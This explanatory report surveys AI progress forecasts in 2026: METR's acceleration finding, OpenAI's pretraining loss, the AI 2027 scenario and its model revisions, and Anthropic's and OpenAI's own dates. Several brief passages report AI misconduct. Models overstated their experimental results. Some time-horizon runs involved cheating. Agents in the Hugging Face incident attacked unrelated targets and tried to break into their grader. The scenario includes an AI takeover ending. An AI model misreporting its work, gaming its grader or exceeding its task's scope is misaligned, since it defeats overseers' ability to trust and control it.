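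On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without accepting that AI had already doubled its pace.

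### OpenAI's pretraining record

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published a very different kind of evidence. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In that stage a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The measure is the loss, or log-perplexity:

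L = −(1/N) · Σ log p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured the loss on passages from its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which (with natural logarithms) corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37%. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.91 and 40%. For the model that began to produce OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs, they were about 0.76 and 47%.

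*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's models improve by the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly every six months.

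That does not mean OpenAI's research is seven times as fast. The comparison of individual models in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was still far more capable, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training and taught its models to reason. The old rate therefore leaves out most of the progress of those years, and almost any real improvement in pretraining would look dramatic compared with it.

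The measurement may exaggerate the change. OpenAI's set of unseen code is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. If the new tokens were longer and so harder to predict, the switch would have hidden some of the earlier progress. But it would not explain why the loss has fallen so quickly since February 2026, two years later.

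OpenAI's record therefore supports METR's finding of an acceleration and extends it to a second company, but it is little evidence of how much AI contributed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Pachocki expects AI to contribute more soon, and thinks it could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

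OpenAI's decision to publish also weakens Anthropic's case for secrecy. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains similar figures for Anthropic's models. He argues that those figures can't be so commercially sensitive if a direct rival has released its own.

### Tests of AI doing research alone

Direct tests of AI models as researchers have been much less impressive. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

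Two newer models did better but also did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results can't show how well they invent new methods.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

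These tests are compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's researchers choose the questions, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to try next, while AI does more and more of the remaining work. That can double the pace of research even if the same AI, working alone, would produce little of value. But a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would also have to match the best humans at the choices that Anthropic's staff still make. A project that requires one original idea is a hard test, and two or three projects are a small sample. Still, these are the only tests here that measure research without human direction, and the models failed at the part of research where they would have to improve most for a SAR to arrive in 2027.

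## AI 2027: the scenario, its model and its revisions

Five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier, its fourth revision in less than a year. After publishing AI 2027, the scenario that made it known, the group had moved its forecasts later by years and then reversed most of that change. It made some of these revisions because of new evidence about AI and others because it had corrected its own model.

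### From coding agents to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents can order food and fill in spreadsheets but often make mistakes, while specialised coding agents sometimes save programmers days of work. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest data centres and trains Agent-1, using 200 times GPT-4's training computation. During 2026, AI takes over more of the company's programming, and the Chinese government pools the country's AI projects.

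Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, gives dates for the remaining steps. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. That research produces better agents, which speed it up further. China steals the leading American model's trained parameters and stays close behind. AI passes human level around the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario then has two possible endings, one in which the race continues and AI eventually wipes out humanity, and another in which OpenBrain slows down in time.

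The authors wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped the result and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had used a similar approach in a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. He correctly predicted models that reason in writing and training runs costing $100 million, but he also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

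A scenario this detailed is unlikely to be right on every point, even if its main storyline is correct. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the scenario's AIs develop.

The date was also less certain than the title suggested. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. For AGI in the sense of TED-AI, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. It moved to 2028 only in February 2025, when the text was nearly finished and rewriting the story around a new date would have been a lot of work.

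### The original model and its critics

AI 2027 came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder (AC) in the same team's later forecasts. One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research benchmarks, then added time for the differences between benchmarks and real work.

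The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected in 2025 that the first version's conclusion depended more on the assumed shape of the curve than on data. In the authors' preferred version, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

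A model that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches 20,000 hours, about ten working years, after 31 months. One that starts with a one-second horizon takes 37 months. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds only six months, whereas with a constant doubling time it would add almost four years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them, but did not accept that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They defend the upward bend by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date. That is a reason to expect a bend, but it doesn't determine when the bend starts or how sharp it is. At their median settings, the original model gave January 2027 with the bend and September 2028 without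 it.

The authors had also shared an incorrect chart, which showed a time-horizon curve that the model had not produced. They later found a deeper fault themselves. The model implied that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever. In practice, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the extra speed fades unless research effort keeps growing. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

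Other critics rejected the whole exercise, including the neuroscientist Gary Marcus, who called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" (quoted in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*). A vivid story can make a chain of uncertain events feel more probable than it is. But *AI 2027* also gives many dated numbers that others can check, which makes it much easier to grade than most predictions about AGI.

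### How the current model works

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the original in December 2025, combines everything that makes AI better into one quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company trains a model with three times as much computing power, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute rises sixfold. The current version converts effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), adding the same number of points for each tenfold increase.

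The model first estimates how much effective compute an AC requires. In the original version of this step, the authors guessed what time horizon an AC would need and used METR's trend to find the corresponding effective compute. They then projected effective compute forward, allowing for possible shortages of chips, money and energy, and for AI's own contribution to research. Repeating the calculation many times with different settings produces a spread of dates.

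Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separates an AC from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but it still needs computing power to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland estimates that a company's best researcher gets about four times as much out of an experiment as the median one. The time between an AC and a SAR therefore depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves.

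After a SAR arrives, AI does all the research, and the main uncertainty is whether progress accelerates itself. The model represents this with b, the time one doubling of AI's contribution to research takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, the next takes 4.2 months, and the infinite series of doublings would finish within 20 months. If b is 1.2, the first three doublings take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, and progress from taste alone slows down.

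The original model had a b of about 0.7. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated a median b of 1.2, but b was below 1 in 38% of its simulations and 0.7 or less in 17%. Growing supplies of computing power can also keep progress fast when b is above 1. The model therefore allows for both an explosion that lasts months and one that stalls until companies build more data centres.

The predicted date of an AC depends most on three guesses: the current doubling time of the time horizon, how much later doublings speed up, and the horizon that an AC needs. With Kokotajlo's December settings, the model gave 2029. Without the speedup in later doublings, it gave 2034. Without the speedup but with a doubling time of about four months, the recent rate, it gave 2030. The length of the period after an AC depends most on how quickly taste improves with effective compute, and there is much less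 data on that.

### Four revisions in less than a year

The table shows each author's median date. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model, published a first forecast in August 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
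| December 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | | |

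The December revision came mainly from better modelling rather than disappointing AI progress. With Lifland's median settings, the new model put full coding automation five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from weaker effects of AI research before that point, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, one from the need for computing power to run experiments, and one from updated estimates of other settings.

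Newspapers reported a delay to the predicted date. The authors correctly objected that the articles had compared an old most likely year with a new median. But the median forecasts for TED-AI had also moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

In April 2026, the dates moved earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

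By August, the authors had become unhappy with relying on a horizon that nobody knew how to choose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the capability an AC needs. Their favourite uses coding uplift, u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

u(t) − 1 = (u0 − 1) · 2^(t/d)

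Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. A current uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, would bring the date forward to September 2027. A current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would delay it to spring 2030.

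The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding agent, and the later one a different kind of average. Allowing for an unusually strong new model lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

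The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI, and the method extends that relationship to the revenue an AC might bring. Revenue is easy to measure, but the level that corresponds to an AC is another guess.

All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's settings, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared, partly because the same people chose the settings for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. The methods also shared a model of how automation affects the pace of research, and METR's report cast doubt on that model less than three months later.

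### How the scenario has done so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo also compare the scenario with actual events. For each measurable prediction, they divide the progress that occurred by the progress the scenario described. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Further data had raised the figure to about 75% by July 2026, and the August estimate was a range of 70–90%.

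The overall grade combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion when the scenario predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a curve the original model actually produced, but only 0.66 times as fast as the one in the mistaken chart. Averaging the predictions individually rather than by category gives an overall grade of 75% instead of about 65%.

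By the authors' own estimate, research uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The newsletter Second Thoughts highlighted this figure and argued that the overall grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The reply was that revenue, which reflects real use, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. But uplift matters most to the scenario because it drives everything that happens in 2027. The authors had also lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning.

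By August, the authors knew of no Chinese consolidation of AI projects like the one the scenario placed in mid-2026, and they did not think Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the fictional company's level of security.

The grades imply later dates for full coding automation, which the scenario reaches around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Both dates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even when AI research in the scenario speeds up dramatically.

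### From METR's figures to a forecast for 2027

The November update begins with two numbers from METR: Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's more exact estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, gives that result if AI is credited with 80% of the extra 0.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

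Dividing 1.9 by the pace without AI, which would be 1.18, gives a similar figure of 1.6.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. With METR's low and high speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, AI's effect would be 1.24 or 2.6 if it accounted for 80% of the increase. The 80% is a guess, and if AI accounted for only half of the increase, its effect would be 1.45. Part of the reasoning for the 80%, as Rodriguez summarises it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, is that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

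By the authors' reckoning, the scenario would not reach a 1.7-fold acceleration until five months later, around April 2027.

Average progress since April 2025 has run at 75% of the scenario's pace, so 19 months of real time have covered about 14 months of the story. By November 2026, the world had reached the scenario's June 2026 on average, five months behind schedule. But if METR is right, the world is five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI is speeding up research. Uplift would then have gone from the scenario's worst prediction to one that reality has overtaken, and the world should cover the rest of the scenario faster than the 75% grade implies.

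But the comparison combines a broad grade with a measurement of one company. METR found that progress had been faster since October 2025, so much of the apparent jump between August and November comes from new information about an earlier acceleration, not from a sudden takeoff in research. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the five-month lead would shrink and perhaps disappear.

The authors then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

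| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
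| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that automation will not speed up progress any further, and its date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. The estimate based on uplift per ECI point is December if staff reports are taken at face value, and July if automation contributed almost nothing a year ago and its contribution has grown since. Staff may overstate their productivity, which would make the mid-2028 date too early, but the authors also see reasons to expect faster growth than that method assumes. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own research without more computing power.

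Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the six methods are not independent. Most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic, over a year or less, to a capability that no model has shown. The authors name METR's report as their most important source, but a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the report "is missing too much".

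### What the model can still support

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the model that METR's finding contradicted. In August, that model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three authors'.

To produce a new forecast, the authors kept the simulations that matched METR's estimate and discarded the rest. This is a sound way to learn from new data if the model is right and only its settings were uncertain. But a result this improbable is also a reason to doubt the model itself. Imagine someone who had given the model an 80% chance of being broadly right, and a 20% chance to some alternative in which the acceleration had a 30% probability. Taking the model's figure as 4%, the revised chance that the model is right is

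(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%

The numbers are invented, but filtering leaves out this step. It treats the few simulations that the authors considered least likely as a guide to the next few months.

In the typical one of those simulations, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company by September 2026. Early results from P-Zero Research, which the authors mention, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research choices that a computer can check. But in Epoch AI's test, the two models that had to invent a training method without knowing the human one achieved only a small part of its gain. If AI's taste on open-ended problems is well below the median researcher's, February is too early. The filtered date also moves later when the simulations must match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is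 slower than in most of the simulations that would otherwise be kept.

The authors looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. The December corrections are an obvious candidate. They reduced the modeled effect of AI on research before full coding automation, which added about two years to the forecast, but METR now reports a large effect at that stage. The correction for diminishing returns may still be sound, but the estimates of AI's early contribution could have become too low. METR's figure could also be wrong, in which case the model's error is smaller than it seems.

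Kokotajlo's intuition did better than the model in this case. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps a year or two late, but trusted the model over that intuition and moved to a later date. thezvi criticises forecasters for the opposite mistake in November, when they were slow to move their dates closer. The companies had been reporting faster research for months, so forecasters should have updated sooner and needed a smaller correction when METR confirmed the speedup.

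The model remains useful for working out how one change affects another, such as how long a SAR would be delayed if computing power grew more slowly, but it cannot justify forecasting a particular month. The case for a SAR in 2027 therefore depends on METR's measurement and on the simpler extrapolations, whose dates run from July 2027 to mid-2028. A six-month delay would move all of those dates past the end of 2027.

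## The companies' own dates: Anthropic's early 2027 and OpenAI's March 2028

AI companies know more about their models than outside forecasters do, and some have given dates for when they expect advanced AI. Anthropic gave the earliest. In March 2025 it said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That is sooner than nearly every date the AI Futures Project now gives for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), even though powerful AI must excel in many more fields than a SAR. Anthropic's prediction will probably be wrong, but AI improved faster in 2026 than one of its leading critics expected.

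### What Anthropic predicted

The prediction is part of the recommendations that Anthropic made for the US government's AI Action Plan. They cite *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which describes powerful AI as follows:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
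- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a smart employee would.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

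Anthropic's confidence is less clear. Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its formal submission to the government, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Only the web page announcing the submission used the words "we expect". The phrase "could emerge as soon as" would still be true if powerful AI arrived in 2040. But Anthropic did commit to a later deadline in the submission, writing that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

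### A test the prediction can fail

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took Anthropic's prediction to mean a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and worked out what such an AI would have to be able to do. It could do virtually all of AI research and development without human help, at roughly human speed or faster. In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory. It could also do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States.

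Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could do none of the three by the start of July 2027. This test is generous because he takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, and because an AI that could do only one of the three would leave the prediction open to dispute. AI research is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies, because the companies will automate their own work as soon as they can. Anthropic did not promise to release powerful AI, so it could exist in secret for a while, but Greenblatt expects that strong public evidence would soon follow.

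Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. At the old doubling time of seven months, METR's 50% time horizon would reach only 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of full automation of engineering. Faster engineering would not make up the difference quickly, since he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%. Even after engineering was automated, powerful AI might take another one to four years. Meeting Anthropic's date would therefore probably require a breakthrough that pushed progress well above the trend, and he thought such breakthroughs happened about once a decade.

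### Anthropic's path through 2026

Anthropic published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, which roughly reaches powerful AI in September 2027. He estimated that the real world in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before powerful AI. To fit those 27 months into the 17 between October 2025 and March 2027, he compressed them to about 60% of their length.

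The task lengths in the path are for a company's own engineering work. Greenblatt guessed that models' horizons on such work were half as long as on METR's tasks, and the table uses the same conversion.

| 2026 | What the path required | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 6 hours on company tasks. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April | Task length narrowly missed. Speed met, if staff were roughly right |
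| June | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 6 or 36 hours on company tasks, depending on whether runs with cheating count as failures or not at all | Task length missed. Speed cannot be judged |
| September | Engineers work 5 times as fast. AI usually completes tasks of many months and can do most of a junior research engineer's job | GPT-6 Astra, which METR measured in November, had a horizon of about 20 hours on company tasks. Anthropic's staff had reported about sixfold uplift with Claude Mythos 5 | Task length missed. Speed cannot be judged |
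| December | AI does virtually all research engineering. Shortly before, it can usually rebuild a program as large as the Rust compiler from scratch | In October, AI still helped Anthropic's researchers mainly as an assistant. Models make long progress on big projects that are easy to check, but the code can be poor | Full automation missed so far. Large projects cannot be judged |

The evidence on speed is weak because it relies on staff's own estimates. Kokotajlo's August estimate, a coding uplift of 2, would meet the March requirement but not the June one.

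Task length gives a clearer result. The March milestone, a day's work, corresponds to 16 hours on METR's tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, reached at least 16 hours, so the milestone was met only about a month late. The June milestone, two weeks' work, corresponds to 160 hours, and the best model measured by November reached about 40. If task length doubles every four months, models will reach 160 hours thirteen months late, around July 2027, which is also Greenblatt's deadline for powerful AI itself.

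Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow. He expected AI in December 2026 to be where Anthropic's path put it in March, completing day-long tasks about half the time. The actual horizon was 20 hours, about two and a half times as long (1.3 doublings). But models in November were still more than four doublings short of what Anthropic's path required for September, if "many months" means at least three months (500 hours). Redwood Research had said in advance that if the result fell between the two forecasts, Greenblatt should expect powerful AI somewhat sooner and Anthropic should expect it later.

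The conversion is a guess, and Naam's figures for real tasks at Google and OpenAI suggest it may overstate the models' abilities. If so, Anthropic's path was further off than the conversion implies, and Greenblatt's forecast may not have been too slow.

### Which parts of the definition AI meets

AI already meets one part of the definition of powerful AI, the requirement to prove unsolved theorems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also implies two other central conjectures of analysis. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Few human mathematicians have produced work of this importance.

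It does not succeed at every problem. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts OpenAI posted in October included solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. A Nobel winner who could make progress on one in eleven open problems across a whole subject, at the first attempt, would still outperform every other.

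Results in theoretical physics look similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations that would typically take a world expert a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 each, and found errors in some of the human solutions. But every question had a definite answer, and choosing which calculations are worth doing is a separate skill, which models lacked when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. Success in mathematics and physics calculations is also little evidence of how well models can write novels or do laboratory biology, where no program can check the result.

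The best single measure for remote work is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), which tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges compare the agents' work with the freelancers'. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

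Powerful AI should manage nearly all such projects. A rough way to extend the trend is to use the odds of success, s / (1 − s), since a percentage cannot keep multiplying past 100:

| Date | Success rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.70 |
| July 2027, at the same rate | About 85% | 5.6 |
| Late August 2027, at the same rate | 90% | 9 |

The odds grew 27-fold in a little over a year. If they keep growing at that rate, the best agent will be near 85% at Greenblatt's deadline. Two data points can't establish a trend, and the remaining projects may be harder than the ones AI already completes. Still, of the measures of ordinary work, this one comes closest to supporting Anthropic's forecast. It falls short of the third test because a freelance project has a brief and a clear end, while an employee has to deal with colleagues, old decisions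 and changing priorities. When Hong tried models on Epoch AI's own office work, none was good enough to employ.

Agents can now work for days, as the definition requires. Dozens of Claude agents under one researcher spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). But the definition also requires the judgement of a smart employee who knows when to check with someone. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that graded them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

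Automated AI research is the requirement that matters most for the date, and AI does not meet it. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company could not yet have an AI system design and develop its own successor autonomously, and that reaching that point was not inevitable. METR reached a similar conclusion in October. For the prediction to hold, AI would have to go from assisting Anthropic's researchers to replacing them in about seven months.

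### Amodei's forecasts about code

Amodei also made a more specific prediction, and its deadlines have passed. In March 2025, he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said the world might reach a point within twelve months where "AI is writing essentially all of the code."

Redwood Research estimated that AI was not writing 90% of code by the first date, September 2025, even at Anthropic, although it probably wrote most of the code the company kept. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Amodei's second prediction, which he had hedged with "may", also missed its date of March 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a much weaker but true claim, that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

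He predicted the direction correctly but expected the change too soon. Even an accurate forecast would have been weak evidence of how close AI was to replacing engineers. According to the same Fortune report, Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If people wrote 20% of it, they were writing 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much code as when they wrote nearly all of it. The human share would have to fall below 12.5% before engineers wrote less code than they used to.

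### What Anthropic says now

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like its original view. In 2026 Amodei's public estimates became ranges. Semafor summarised his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as saying that powerful AI could be two years away. In a February interview, *We are near the end of the exponential* (Patel, 2026), Amodei said he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" in one to three years and was nearly certain of it by 2035. The original date of early 2027 is at the very start of that one-to-three-year range, which runs from February 2027 to February 2029.

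Since September, Amodei has spoken more about how fast AI is progressing than about what it will lead to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping build its successors. It warns that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. It also proposes slowing down to gain a year or two before models reach critical capability levels, which makes sense only if Amodei thinks those levels are close. CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* quotes him as saying that he had not fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like.

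Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and asks for laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That process is the most likely way for Anthropic's own prediction to come true, so the laws would make the prediction less likely.

Anthropic's voluntary delays are too short to explain missing its forecast date by many months. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a dangerous level, which would make the total delay 84 days.

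A second measure affects the date more directly. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). To have powerful AI by early 2027, Anthropic will probably have to improve models it has already pretrained. The new model might be ready by July, but that would leave little time for it to help build another.

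### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2025, OpenAI announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates, and Redwood Research could not tell whether they were forecasts or just ambitious targets.

The first goal is difficult to score because nobody agrees on what an AI intern has to do. Interns usually work on questions that someone else has chosen, and a supervisor checks the results. Agents could do much of that by September. The rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would be disappointing but not surprising from an intern. By that standard, OpenAI roughly met its goal. A higher standard is that an intern can be trusted with a small project from start to finish, and the same study suggests that AI had not reached it.

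The March 2028 goal is still fifteen months away. OpenAI's automated researcher would have to choose good ideas as well as carry them out, and models are still poor at choosing them. Progress has sped up since OpenAI set the goal, which makes it more plausible. The AI Futures Project now thinks even a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is likely to arrive before OpenAI's deadline.

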